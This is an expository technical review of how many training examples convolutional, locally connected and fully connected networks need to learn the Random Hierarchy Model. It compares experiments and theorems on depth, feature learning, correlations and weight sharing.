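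A learner that does not rely on the label at every level can need far fewer examples. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* analyses a clustering algorithm that starts without labels. For each group, the algorithm records which symbols tend to occur in a neighbouring group with the same grandparent. Synonyms have the same neighbours on average, so the algorithm clusters groups with similar records, replaces each group with the name of its cluster and repeats the procedure on the shorter string. The prediction target is equally close at every level, and about v·m³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for all levels below the label, whatever the depth. In simulations with five levels, the number of examples needed grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3.

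For a task with five levels, groups of three and n_c = v = m = 8, the matched CNN's formula gives 262,144 labelled examples, whereas v·m³ is 4,096. Labels are then needed only to sort the topmost groups into classes. The exponential growth with depth therefore comes from using the label as the only target, and hierarchical data do not always require such growth. However, the method would fail on the running example because neighbouring symbols there are uncorrelated.

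### A proof for layer-by-layer training

Cagnetta and colleagues proved that one gradient step can merge synonyms in a simplified network, but for deep networks they gave only experiments and a heuristic argument. In 2026, Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the RHM from close to m^L examples if its layers are trained one after another.

The network uses the correct group size s, so its patches match the task. Each layer combines a fixed random map with a matrix of trainable weights. The map places nearly identical patches close together and clearly different patches almost at right angles. Starting at the input, each layer in turn learns to predict the label directly from the first patch at its level, using new examples. Only one matrix changes at a time, and the loss is a squared error with a penalty on large weights, so each layer's training problem has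 a single minimum, which gradient descent reliably finds.

The best prediction from a single group is a list of probabilities, one for each class. Synonyms have the same list, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, which can represent their hidden parent. The random map in the next layer separates the outputs for different parents again, which serves the same purpose as the clustering step. Using only the first patch loses nothing in the end, because the same filters apply at every position and the single patch at the top depends on the whole input.

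Ren and colleagues keep the structure of the original model but require every vocabulary, including the set of classes, to have the same size v. No possible group may be far rarer in the first patch than the others. Their main condition sets a minimum signal at each level. At level l, the probability lists of two groups that are not synonyms must differ by at least K·m^(−l/2), where K may not be too small. They number the levels from the label downwards, so level L is the input, which Cagnetta and colleagues call level 1. The condition therefore allows the signal to weaken by a factor of √m with each step away from the label, as in the heuristic calculation.

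The number of examples follows in much the same way too. Estimating a probability list from N examples leaves an error of about 1/√N, so telling apart lists that differ by m^(−l/2) takes about m^l examples. The sum over all levels is a geometric series in which the input level dominates. Up to a constant factor, the total is at most

κ · v² · m² · s · L · log²(v·m·κ/δ) · K^(−2) · m^L,

where κ describes how unevenly the groups occur and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

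The factors in front of m^L are large. In the running example, v²·m²·s·L is 24,576, and multiplying it by m^L gives 12.6 million, before the logarithm and the constants. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the guarantee has no practical value for a task of this size. It becomes informative for long inputs. Ren and colleagues consider tasks in which m, v and s grow like log d and L grows like log d/log log d. All the other factors then grow more slowly than any power of d, so m^L determines how fast the total grows. For this case they also proved that randomly drawn rules very probably satisfy the signal condition, if the draw makes all symbols equally common in first position.

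The theorem establishes the factor m^L for a sufficient amount of data, but it does not rule out that a matched network could learn from fewer examples. It also does not establish the factor n_c or cover the networks in the experiments, which trained all their layers together.

It also depends on the network having the right patches from the start. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to a learner that does not know the shape of the hierarchy. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, without using knowledge of the hierarchy in the architecture or the training algorithm. According to Ren and colleagues, however, the training data in that proof include the correct intermediate results, which a learner on the RHM never receives.

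## How many more examples deep fully connected networks need

A deep FCN has no patches to match to the task. In an appendix to their 2023 study, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many more examples it needs on the RHM as a result. Their deep FCNs learned the task but needed about s^L times as many examples as matched CNNs. In the running example this factor is 2³ = 8, so an FCN needs about 32,768 examples and a matched CNN about 4,096.

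### The experiment

In the running example, an FCN receives the 64 numbers of an input as a single list. A matched CNN starts with much more information because its wiring groups the numbers into eight symbols and the symbols into four pairs.

Cagnetta and colleagues otherwise treated the two kinds of network alike. Every hidden layer of the FCN had H units, with H in the same range as the CNN's number of filters, and both networks used the same readout scaling and training procedure. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, fell from 0.1 to 0.01 over 100 passes through the training set.

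Every task had groups of two symbols and equal values of m, n_c and v. The tasks differed in this shared value and in the number of levels L. For each task, Cagnetta and colleagues trained FCNs of depth L and FCNs of depth 6, which was always greater than L. The learning curves dropped steeply, like those of the CNNs, and were roughly the same for both depths.

The drop came later than for the matched CNNs, by a factor of about s^L whatever the shared value of m, n_c and v. The number of examples an FCN needs is therefore

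P* ≈ s^L · n_c · m^L = n_c · (s·m)^L.

According to the second form, an FCN learning a task with eight rules per symbol and groups of two needs as many examples as a matched CNN would need if there were sixteen rules per symbol.

### From a factor to an exponent

Because s^L is the input length d, the FCN needs d times as many examples as the matched CNN. The matched CNN's requirement grows as d^(ln m/ln s), and the FCN's as d^(1 + ln m/ln s). In the running example, these exponents are 3 and 4. The next table lists the values of the two formulas for n_c = v = m = 8 and s = 2.

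| Levels L | Input length d | Matched CNN | Factor s^L | Deep FCN | FCN's share of all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4 | 2,048 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 16 | 524,288 | 0.0000002% |

When the input length doubles, an FCN needs 16 times as many labelled examples and a matched CNN needs 8 times as many. With a million examples, a matched CNN could learn a task with five levels and 32 symbols, while an FCN could learn only one with four levels and 16 symbols.

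Whether this difference is large depends on what it is compared with. In their main text, Cagnetta and colleagues group deep FCNs with CNNs as networks that escape the curse of dimensionality, and they mention the extra factor only in the appendix. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* cites their study as showing that sample complexity depends only mildly on architecture, provided the network is deep enough. "Mildly" is fair compared with a requirement that grows exponentially with d, but less apt for somebody who has to collect half a million labelled examples instead of 33,000.

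If the formula holds for inputs as long as those at four levels, the FCN needs only about two of every billion possible inputs to learn the task, even though nothing in its wiring reflects the hierarchy. Correct wiring would then not be necessary for learning a hierarchical task from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### How far the measurement reaches

Cagnetta and colleagues say only that there "seems" to be a factor, and the evidence for its exact form is thin. The text of their appendix gives it as 2^L, but the figure caption gives it as s^L. The two forms cannot be distinguished in the experiment because every group had two symbols, so s was 2.

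Testing groups of three would distinguish a factor of s^L from a factor of 2^L. With three levels and n_c = v = m = 8, a matched CNN should again need about 4,096 examples. An FCN would need 110,592 if the factor is s^L and 32,768 if it is 2^L. A factor of s^L would raise the exponent of d by one, while a factor of 2^L would raise it by ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, for groups of three, and by less for larger groups.

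The range of L is a more serious limitation. Since depth 6 always exceeded L, no task had more than five levels. Over that range, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from something much slower:

| Levels L | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^L | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| L² | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

There is no particular reason to expect a factor of L², but measurements at a few small values of L could hardly rule it out. Since L = log₂ d, where d is the input length, L² grows more slowly than any positive power of d and would leave the exponent of d unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that FCNs need several times as much data on small RHM tasks, but much weaker evidence that the exponent rises by one.

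The evidence that the factor does not depend on m, n_c or v is also limited. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the number of rules and the number of classes separately for CNNs, but changed all three values together for FCNs, so they would have missed any dependence on a ratio such as m/v. For instance, a factor of (s·m/v)^L equals s^L whenever m = v.

Setting m = v may also have made the task harder for the FCN. With groups of two, this setting leaves the symbols of an input uncorrelated, so the network can learn which symbols form a pair only from the labels. With fewer rules, symbols from the same pair would be correlated, and an FCN might need fewer examples to find the pairs.

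Two-level tasks are a poor test also because the formula gives 4v³ examples for them, out of v⁴ possible inputs. That is half of all inputs for v = 8 and all of them for v = 4. Only two-level tasks with a much larger vocabulary can show whether an FCN has learned the rules from a small sample.

The depth of the FCNs is also unclear. The main text describes FCNs deeper than L, the appendix FCNs deeper than L + 1, and the caption FCNs of depth L and depth 6. If the depths in the caption include the readout layer, as Cagnetta and colleagues' depths for CNNs do, the shallower FCNs had one hidden layer fewer than the matched CNN. For a two-level task, that would leave a single hidden layer, and the same study found that such networks need a large share of all possible inputs. This suggests that the depths in the caption include only hidden layers, though the wording is ambiguous.

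An independent replication would help with all of this. Petrini's thesis, which includes a 2023 version of the RHM study, describes experiments with matched CNNs and one-hidden-layer FCNs. It lists the ability of FCNs to learn local connections as one of the questions the RHM could help answer. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* cites the result for deep FCNs, but its own experiments compare CNNs with LCNs.

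### Depth, width and the number of weights

The FCN did not necessarily have more weights to determine than the CNN in this experiment, so the number of weights may not explain the gap. Each CNN filter in the second and third layers reads the values of all H filters at two positions, so it has 2H weights, while a unit in the FCN has only H. The following counts are for the running example with H = 256 and leave out the constant that each unit adds to its sum.

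| Network | Weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| FCN with three hidden layers | 149,504 | about 32,768 |
| Matched CNN with three hidden layers | 268,288 | about 4,096 |
| FCN with six hidden layers | 346,112 | about 32,768 |

The matched CNN has more weights than the smaller FCN and fewer than the larger one, yet it needs only an eighth as many examples as either. The larger FCN is more than twice the size of the smaller one, but both need about the same amount of data.

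The FCNs' limited width is unlikely to explain the gap, since Cagnetta and colleagues report that making the hidden layers wider affected none of their results. Width was a plausible concern because the FCN's first layer has only 256 units in total, whereas a CNN with 256 filters applies them at each of four positions, which gives its first layer 1,024 units. An FCN that used a separate unit to detect each of the 64 pairs at each of the four positions would need all 256 of its units. Longer inputs have more positions, but H stays the same.

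Cagnetta and colleagues report that extra depth makes no difference, but they do not explain why. A possible reason is that the number of examples needed depends on the strength of the signal from the lowest-level rules, which is a property of the data that adding layers does not change.

Extra layers need not do any harm either. The hidden units in these networks replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. All values after the first hidden layer are therefore zero or positive, and a further layer can copy them. A network with six hidden layers can therefore compute anything that a network of the same width with three can. Gradient descent might still need more examples to find suitable weights in the deeper network. The similar learning curves indicate that it doesn't, though only over a small range of depths. Six layers are four more than necessary for a two-level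 task, but only one more for a five-level task. Networks with dozens of layers could behave differently.

Depth can't make up for the missing patches. A deep FCN has enough layers to merge synonyms level by level, and adding more layers does not reduce the factor s^L.

### What the extra examples may be for

If the extra factor is independent of m, n_c and v, it depends only on the shape of the hierarchy, given by s and L, and the FCN's requirement grows with the number of rules and classes as n_c·m^L, just like the matched CNN's. A natural interpretation is that an FCN learns the rules from the same signals as a matched CNN and uses the extra examples to learn which inputs belong together.

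This is an interpretation, as Cagnetta and colleagues do not derive the factor. Their comparison of signal and noise assumes that the learner already knows which symbols form a patch, and it gives n_c·m^L with no further dependence on s. They also do not report synonym sensitivity for deep FCNs. It would be useful to know whether the first-layer weights of a trained FCN concentrate on pairs of neighbouring symbols, and at what training set size.

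Eight symbols can form four pairs in 105 ways, and the four pairs can form two larger groups in three ways, which makes 315 possible hierarchies. The FCN therefore lacks only a little over 8 bits of information, enough to pick one hierarchy out of 315. A label with eight equally likely values provides up to 3 bits, so three additional examples could in principle be enough for a learner that searches through every hierarchy and every set of rules. The FCN needs 28,672 additional examples, and nearly all of them must be needed because of how gradient descent uses data. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that an FCN with a suitable training algorithm needs no more data than a CNN.

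Sampling noise is one possible mechanism. A first-layer unit sums over a single pair of symbols in the matched CNN, but over all d/s pairs in an FCN. The weights for each pair contain random errors because the training set is finite. If these errors are independent, the variance of their sum is d/s times as large as for one pair, so reducing it to the same level takes d/s times as many examples. The resulting factor, s^(L−1), is 4 in the running example instead of the measured 8, but it grows with L at the same rate. This estimate is crude because it treats the other pairs as pure noise, although they also contain information about the label, and because it covers only the first few steps of training.

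Another possible cause is that an FCN has no weight sharing, so it has to learn the same rules again at every position, and the number of positions also grows as s^L. The one-step calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues suggests that this should not matter, since every example contains all the positions, but a proper test requires an LCN. The cause could also be rotational symmetry. Training an FCN from random weights works the same way if the whole input space is rotated, and proofs of a gap on simpler tasks rely on this symmetry. More than one of these explanations could be true.

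### A proof for networks without a built-in hierarchy

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, by Amit Daniely, includes a theorem about residual networks whose wiring does not reflect the task's hierarchy. The learner is given n yes-or-no labels for each training example. These labels form a hierarchy in which the lowest are simple functions of the input and those at each higher level are simple functions of labels at lower levels. For a photograph, the lowest labels might record whether a given pixel is red, the next ones whether there is a curved line, and the ones after that whether there is a leaf. The learner is not told which labels belong to which level.

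A label is "simple" here if it is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K, with limits on how large the coefficients may be and how close to zero the polynomial may come.

Apart from the first and last, every layer of the residual network computes

x + W₂ σ(W₁x + b).

The weights W₁ and b are random and stay fixed. W₂ starts at zero, so an untrained layer passes on its input unchanged. Training proceeds one layer at a time from the input upwards, adjusting each layer's W₂ to improve the predictions of all n labels at once. This problem again has a single minimum.

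The first layer learns the labels at the lowest level, because a weighted sum of enough random units can approximate any low-degree polynomial. Its predictions have the right sign but may still be far from +1 or −1, and the next level's labels may not be simple functions of such rough values. Daniely shows that the following layers push the predictions closer to +1 or −1. Once they are close enough, the next layer can learn the second level, and the process repeats. The network needs enough layers for all these rounds. The network's design depends on the number of levels and on the limits on the polynomials, but not on which labels depend on which.

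For P training examples, the expected error is at most about

D² · (M+1)⁴ · n^(2K+1) / (γ^(2K+4) · P),

leaving out constants and logarithms. D is the number of layers, M limits the size of the coefficients, and γ becomes smaller when the polynomials tolerate less error in the predictions below. For a fixed K, the number of examples needed therefore grows only as a power of the number of labels. The factor D² seems to conflict with the finding that extra depth makes no difference, but it comes from counting trained weights, and an upper limit of this kind does not show that deeper networks really need more data.

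The running example fits this framework if the hidden symbols become visible. Each input has four hidden symbols directly above the bottom row, two above those and the class at the top. With one yes-or-no label for each of the eight possible values of these seven symbols, n is 56. The label for "the first pair comes from A" is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial with one product for each of A's eight pairs. Each product equals 1 if both symbols of that pair are present and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, n^(2K+1) is 56⁵, or about 551 million. Even without the other factors, this is far more than the 16.8 million possible inputs, so the theorem is informative only about growth. Daniely expects the bounds to be far from optimal.

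The larger difference from the RHM is in the labels. A learner on the RHM sees only the class, whereas Daniely's learner would also see the six hidden symbols below it. Ren and colleagues point out that the rules are easy to recover directly when those symbols are visible. In the running example, it takes about 300 random inputs for all 64 pairs to appear in the first position, and each appearance is labeled with the pair's parent. The factor m^L comes from the levels between a pair and the class, and the reason for it disappears when every hidden symbol is labeled. The theorem therefore does not explain how FCNs learn RHM tasks from class labels alone.

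Daniely argues that the assumption of rich labels is closer to practice than it sounds. He suggests that large models succeed partly because the enormous number of descriptions on the internet, from very simple to very complex, form a hierarchy. To support this, he models a human teacher as a circuit of simple functions and the teacher's labels as majority votes among randomly chosen parts of that circuit. With enough such labels, a hierarchy of the required kind almost certainly exists. But he calls the supervision in his theorem extremely strong, because a real training example usually comes with only one of the labels that apply to it. It remains open whether gradient descent on a neural network provably succeeds with that kind of data.

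The theorem also has a version for inputs with many positions, in which the network uses shared weights and has information about which positions are close to each other. In that version, n counts only the labels at one position, not at all positions together, so the bound can be much smaller for long inputs. Both results give only a number of examples that is enough, so they don't prove that the generic network needs more data.

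No comparable theorem seems to exist for an FCN that learns an RHM task from class labels. In their review of earlier work on the RHM, Ren and colleagues list no learning guarantee for any network, and their own guarantee covers only a CNN with the correct patches. Proving the gap would require a lower bound showing that an FCN trained by gradient descent fails when given only as many examples as a matched CNN needs, not just a learning guarantee for FCNs.

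## When the cost becomes exponential: shallow networks, fixed features and missing correlations

A deep FCN needs about s^L times as many examples as a matched CNN, a factor that grows only as a power of the input length. Cagnetta and colleagues also found that the number of examples needed grows much faster if the network has only one hidden layer, if training leaves its features fixed, or if the rules give no local clues about the label. Under these conditions, networks needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs or failed even with nearly all of them. In the last two cases, the networks were CNNs whose wiring matched the hierarchy exactly.

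### One hidden layer

The shallow networks were FCNs with one hidden layer and a readout. Cagnetta and colleagues trained them on two-level tasks with groups of two and equal values of n_c, m and v, so each input had four symbols and there were v⁴ possible inputs. They relaxed the error threshold from the usual 10% of the guessing error to 70%, but the number of examples needed was still proportional to the number of possible inputs.

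| v = m = n_c | Matched CNN (v³) | Deep FCN (4v³) | All possible inputs (v⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |

The shallow FCN needs a fixed fraction of the value in the last column, so doubling v multiplies the data it needs by 16, compared with 8 for both deep networks. Extra width did not help here either, so a lack of hidden units does not explain the failure.

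The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the input length d. If a shallow FCN always needs a fixed fraction of them, its data requirement also grows exponentially, which is the curse of dimensionality. In the running example, it would need a fraction of 16.8 million inputs, while a deep FCN needs about 33,000. But the exponential growth is an extrapolation, because every task in this experiment had d = 4. The measured v⁴ could be either v^d or v^(2L), and for a given v the latter is only a power of d. Repeating the experiment with three levels would distinguish the two, since the first would give v⁸ and the second v⁶.

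There is good reason to expect the worse case, because a network with one hidden layer and a readout can generally apply only one level of rules, and even a two-level task needs two. Still, nobody seems to have proved that shallow networks must need exponentially many examples. In 2026, Ren and colleagues described the requirement of about m^(s^L) examples for shallow networks as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments. Their theorem proves only the other half, that a deep network can learn from about m^L examples.

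### What deep and shallow networks can represent

Older work on depth mostly concerns how large a network must be to represent a function, regardless of how the weights are found. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) studied functions built from two-variable functions arranged in a binary tree. Their main example has eight inputs and the same form as the label in the running example, except that the inputs are continuous and the functions at one level may differ from one another.

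Suppose that all functions involved have r continuous derivatives and that the network's error may be at most ε. A network with one hidden layer then needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) units to approximate any such function of d variables. A deep network that follows the function's tree needs on the order of (d − 1)·ε^(−2/r). For d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 million units against 700. The deep network's tree only has to contain the function's tree. A deep FCN with enough layers and units contains every such tree, so this advantage comes from depth and does not require matched wiring.

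The figure for shallow networks is the best possible for smooth functions in general, but a shallow network might do better on tree-shaped functions alone. Poggio and colleagues thought this unlikely and pointed to particular functions for which other researchers had proved a gap. A more important limitation is that these theorems concern the number of units, not the number of training examples. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an efficient representation may exist without being efficiently learnable from examples.

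Mossel did prove a gap in learning, but he defined "shallow" differently. In the simplest of his models, each object is a sequence of letters and has b children. A child copies each letter from its parent with probability λ and otherwise receives a random one. A shallow algorithm may use the labelled objects only to count how often single letters, or small sets of letters, occur with each label. If λ is between 1/b and 1/√b (0.25 and 0.5 for b = 4) and the alphabet is large enough, these counts contain almost no information about distant ancestors, and the algorithm can do little better than guess. An algorithm that groups close relatives, estimates their parents' sequences and repeats the process one level up can recover the whole tree. Mossel left open whether networks of moderate size with far fewer layers than the tree has levels could estimate ancestors this way.

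Proofs about trained networks are rarer. Ren and colleagues cite two showing that training can achieve more with deeper networks than with shallower ones, and both compare only three layers with two.

### Deep networks with fixed features

Having enough layers does not help if training leaves the hidden representations unchanged. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on two-level tasks, again with groups of two and n_c = m = v. They took the infinite-width limit of matched CNNs and scaled the readout by 1/√H, like the other layers, instead of 1/H. This puts the CNN in the lazy regime, so they computed its kernel from the exact formula and trained a classifier with it until convergence.

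With few examples, the lazy networks made about as many errors as matched CNNs in the feature learning regime. As the training set grew, the feature-learning networks' error dropped towards zero, but the lazy networks' error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

The small task with two classes illustrates why. Suppose that the training set contains a b b a, which comes from A B and is in class 1. Two new inputs end in the same pair:

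| New input | Hidden symbols | Class | Symbols shared with a b b a |
|---|---|---|---|
| c c b a | A B | 1 | none in the first pair, two in the second |
| b a b a | B B | 2 | none in the first pair, two in the second |

The kernel of a matched CNN compares two inputs patch by patch, using the inner product of the patches' encodings. When each possible symbol has its own coordinate, this product counts the positions where the patches agree. Both new inputs are therefore equally similar to the training example, although only one belongs to the same class.

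The kernel method can still learn from other examples that b a in first position goes with class 2, because its prediction can include a separate contribution from each patch. This use of local correlations explains the good start. But the method cannot apply what it has learned about a b to the synonym c c. Its similarities are fixed before training, and since the rules are random, nobody could have built the right synonyms into them. In the running example, each pair of symbols directly below the class can produce 8⁶ = 262,144 different inputs. A network that merges synonyms can treat all of them alike, while a fixed kernel has to handle a vast number of combinations separately.

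This experiment isolates the effect of the training regime well because the networks it compares have the same connectivity. However, like the experiment on shallow networks, it covers only inputs of four symbols, and its networks are at the extreme lazy end of the spectrum.

A theorem on a different task also supports the need for feature learning. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) studied targets of the form F(x) + α·G(F(x)), where F is a simple function and the smaller second term depends on F's output. They proved that a three-layer residual network trained by stochastic gradient descent can reach an error of δ with about 1/δ² examples, provided that δ is not too small relative to α. For some input distributions, no kernel method can get below √δ with the same number of examples. If δ is 0.0001, the kernel's error is at least 0.01.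 The network succeeds because its first hidden layer learns F and its second can then use F to learn the smaller term, with both layers training at the same time. The theorem compares errors at equal amounts of data, so it does not establish that kernel methods need exponentially more data.

### What deep convolutional kernels can learn

Fixed features can be useful for high-dimensional tasks. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, identified which functions the kernels of deep CNNs learn efficiently. A kernel method breaks the target function into components and learns them in a fixed order, roughly one more component for each extra example. For a fully connected kernel, a component's place in this order depends only on how rapidly it varies. The kernel of a deep CNN moves components that depend on a small block of neighbouring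 inputs earlier in the order.

The difference is large if the target is local. For an input of 32 patches with two numbers each, and a target that has one derivative and depends on a single patch, the guaranteed error of the CNN kernel falls roughly as P^(−1/2), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For the fully connected kernel, the error falls roughly as P^(−1/17), so halving it takes 131,072 times as many. The CNN kernel does not require the size of the relevant block in advance. In experiments, the same four-layer kernel learned targets on small and medium-sized blocks efficiently, but suffered from the curse of dimensionality on targets that depended on the whole input.

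The RHM's label depends on the whole input, so this priority for local components gives the kernel only a partial advantage there. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart also studied targets generated by a randomly initialised, infinitely wide CNN with the same tree structure as the learner. They proved that no learning method can then reduce the error faster than P^(−3/32) for inputs of 32 patches. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,600 times as many examples. A tree structure therefore doesn't guarantee that a task is learnable. An infinitely wide random network can combine its inputs in a vast number of ways, whereas 192 rules determine every label in the running example.

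Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart suspected that CNN kernels would also fail on much simpler compositions of functions, and left open whether feature learning would help. Feature learning does help on the RHM, which consists of such compositions over discrete symbols.

### Rules without correlations

Even a matched CNN in the feature learning regime relies on correlations between groups and classes that arise from the random draw of the rules. Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations by choosing rules that spread every group below the top level evenly over the classes at every position, while keeping the hierarchy and the number of rules the same. They then trained matched CNNs on two-level and three-level tasks with groups of two and n_c = m = v. The networks did little better than guessing even when their training sets contained more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when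 v was greater than 2.

With only two symbols, 0 and 1, the rules must look like this, apart from swapping the names of the parents:

| Parent | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 | 1 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 |

A parent is 1 if exactly one of its two children is 1. Over three levels, the label therefore depends on whether the eight input symbols contain an even or odd number of ones. This is the parity problem, a standard example of a function that is simple to compute but hard to learn by gradient descent. Changing any one symbol changes the label, so someone who knows only seven of the symbols still has a 50% chance of guessing the label.

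Larger vocabularies allow similar rules. For example, if the symbols are numbered from 0 to 7 and each parent is the sum of its two children modulo 8, then the class is the sum of all eight input symbols modulo 8. Knowing any seven input symbols still leaves all eight classes equally likely.

The calculation for one gradient step explains why training fails on such rules. The step depends on the excess of a group in one class. Over the full set of inputs this excess is exactly zero, so in a smaller training set it is only sampling noise, and adding examples only reduces that noise. The network therefore never learns the first level of synonyms, which it needs to learn the higher levels.

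Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2017 work by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah on why gradient-based methods cannot learn parity efficiently. The method is the obstacle, because a learner that could search every possible set of rules would need no more examples here than on an ordinary RHM.

Danhofer and colleagues describe a more general barrier. They prove that any function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of a moderate number of functions with few inputs each. Standard assumptions in cryptography imply that no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from examples. Learning them efficiently therefore requires some further property besides compositional structure.

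Clues at intermediate levels are one such property. Danhofer and colleagues give the example of staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, where each variable is +1 or −1. The longest term is a parity. Layer-by-layer gradient descent on a suitable deep network can learn it when the shorter terms are present, because a network that has found x₁ can use it to find x₁x₂, and so on. In the RHM, the uneven spread of groups over the classes provides these intermediate clues.

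### Which conditions matter most

On the RHM, a network's ability to learn from a small share of the inputs depends on sufficient depth, feature learning, and correlations between groups and labels. When all three conditions hold, matching the network's connections to the hierarchy reduces the number of examples needed by a further factor of about s^L.

Matching a CNN's patches to the task cannot make up for a missing condition. The CNNs that failed with fixed features or without correlations already had the right patches. The right patches would not be enough for a shallow network either, because a CNN with one hidden layer can only add up separate contributions from each patch.

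The evidence is strongest for correlations, where the failure occurred at two input lengths and the one-step calculation explains it. For depth and feature learning, the measurements cover only four-symbol inputs, so the exponential cost is less certain than the failure itself. It is also unclear how much depth is sufficient, because Cagnetta and colleagues report results for FCNs with one hidden layer and for FCNs at least as deep as the hierarchy, but not for the depths in between. Training networks with two, three and four hidden layers on a five-level task would show whether the data requirement falls gradually with each added layer or only once the network is as deep as the task.

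## Locality and weight sharing measured separately

A deep FCN has neither patches nor shared weights, so the extra factor of about s^L in the data it needs combines the effects of lacking both. An LCN has patches but no shared weights, so comparing it with a CNN measures the benefit of weight sharing, and comparing it with an FCN measures the benefit of locality.

### A hierarchy with blanks

The LCN measurements on hierarchical classification come from *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, by Umberto Tomasini and Matthieu Wyart. In 2024 they compared matched LCNs and CNNs on the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, a version of the RHM with blank positions. They were mainly interested in the fact that small movements within a photograph don't change what it shows. For example, a picture of a dog still shows a dog if one ear moves slightly. The blanks make room for such movements,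 which are not possible in an RHM string.

Every symbol a rule produces comes with s_0 blanks and takes a random one of the s_0 + 1 positions. A blank at one level expands into a patch of blanks at the level below. The network receives each blank as a column of zeros.

In the small task with two classes, class 2 can produce A C, which can then become c c b b. With one blank per symbol (s_0 = 1), the same choices of rules might give this input:

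```
hidden symbols:   –  A  C  –
input:            – – – –   c – – c   – b – b   – – – –
```

The four symbols can appear in 64 arrangements, all with the same label. In general, the input has d = (s(s_0 + 1))^L positions, of which only s^L hold symbols. A matched network now needs patches of s(s_0 + 1) positions, or four in this example.

### How much data each network needs

Tomasini and Wyart gave both networks L hidden layers with 512 channels each (the number of filters at every position). They set m to its maximum, v^(s−1), and recorded the training set size at which the test error fell to 10%. Up to constant factors, the results followed

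P*_LCN ~ s^(L/2) · (s_0 + 1)^L · n_c · m^L

P*_CNN ~ (s_0 + 1)² · n_c · m^L.

The next table applies these formulas to the running example with different numbers of blanks, setting the constants to 1.

| Blanks per symbol s_0 | Input length d | CNN | LCN | LCN / CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4,096 | about 11,600 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 64 | 16,384 | about 92,700 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 512 | 65,536 | about 741,000 | 11.3 |

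Weight sharing helps more as the number of blanks grows, because a symbol can then appear in more places and an LCN has to learn to recognise it separately in each. The number of examples each network needs is still a power of the input length, so neither suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Lengthening an input with blanks also adds less to the LCN's data requirement than adding levels does. For an input of 64 positions, the LCN needs about 92,700 examples with blanks, but would need about 16.8 million if the same length came from six levels without blanks.

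The laws do not depend on exactly how the blanks are placed. Tomasini and Wyart also let the symbols of a group appear anywhere in their patch, as long as they stayed in order, and the learning curves fitted the same formulas.

The study also measured how sensitive the hidden layers are to symbols moving within their allowed positions. This sensitivity, the sensitivity to synonyms and the test error all fell at the same training set size. The same happened in FCNs, although the study gives no formula for how much data they need. This supports the idea that FCNs also solve the task by merging synonyms and just need more examples to do so.

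### Where the blanks enter the formulas

The factor (s_0 + 1)^L arises because each first-layer weight in an LCN reads one fixed input position. That position holds a symbol only if a symbol landed in the right place at each of the L levels, which happens with probability 1/(s_0 + 1)^L. With three levels and one blank per symbol, the position holds a symbol in one example in eight.

In seven of every eight examples, a given first-layer weight's input is zero. Gradient descent adjusts the weight in proportion to its input, so these examples leave it unchanged. The weight effectively learns from P/8 of the P training examples, and the training set must be eight times as large to provide the same information. Tomasini and Wyart confirmed this by calculating one gradient step in a simplified LCN. On average, the step is the same as on a task without blanks and a training set smaller by a factor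 of (s_0 + 1)^L.

A shared filter is applied to every patch, so it receives symbols in every example. With one blank per symbol, four of the running example's 16 patches contain symbols. A given filter weight is applied to a symbol in half of those four, or two per example on average. With three blanks per symbol, the average falls to one. The CNN's measured data requirement grows as (s_0 + 1)^2, whereas this count suggests it should grow only in proportion to s_0 + 1.

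Tomasini and Wyart say that the square "remains to be understood". Counting arrangements would predict a square for pairs, since the two symbols can take (s_0 + 1)² combinations of places, but it would predict a cube for groups of three, and the experiments with groups of three also fitted a square. Tomasini and Wyart do not derive the LCN's factor s^(L/2) either, and say only that their observations are consistent with it.

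The evidence for both factors comes mainly from the tasks with three levels, because the main experiments used only two or three. With two levels, (s_0 + 1)^L equals (s_0 + 1)^2, so the CNN and the LCN depend on the blanks in the same way. A natural alternative to the factor s^(L/2) is s^(L−1), the number of input patches in a task without blanks, because an LCN has to learn the lowest rules once per patch. Two-level tasks can't distinguish these expressions, since both equal s. With three levels, s^(L/2) and s^(L−1) are 2.8 and 4 for groups of two, and 5.2 and 9 for groups of three.

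### Splitting the gap between CNNs and FCNs

Without blanks, the two formulas can be set beside the FCN's measured requirement of about s^L·n_c·m^L.

| Network | Formula | Running example | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | n_c·m^L | 4,096 | d³ |
| LCN | s^(L/2)·n_c·m^L | about 11,600 | d^3.5 |
| FCN | s^L·n_c·m^L | 32,768 | d⁴ |

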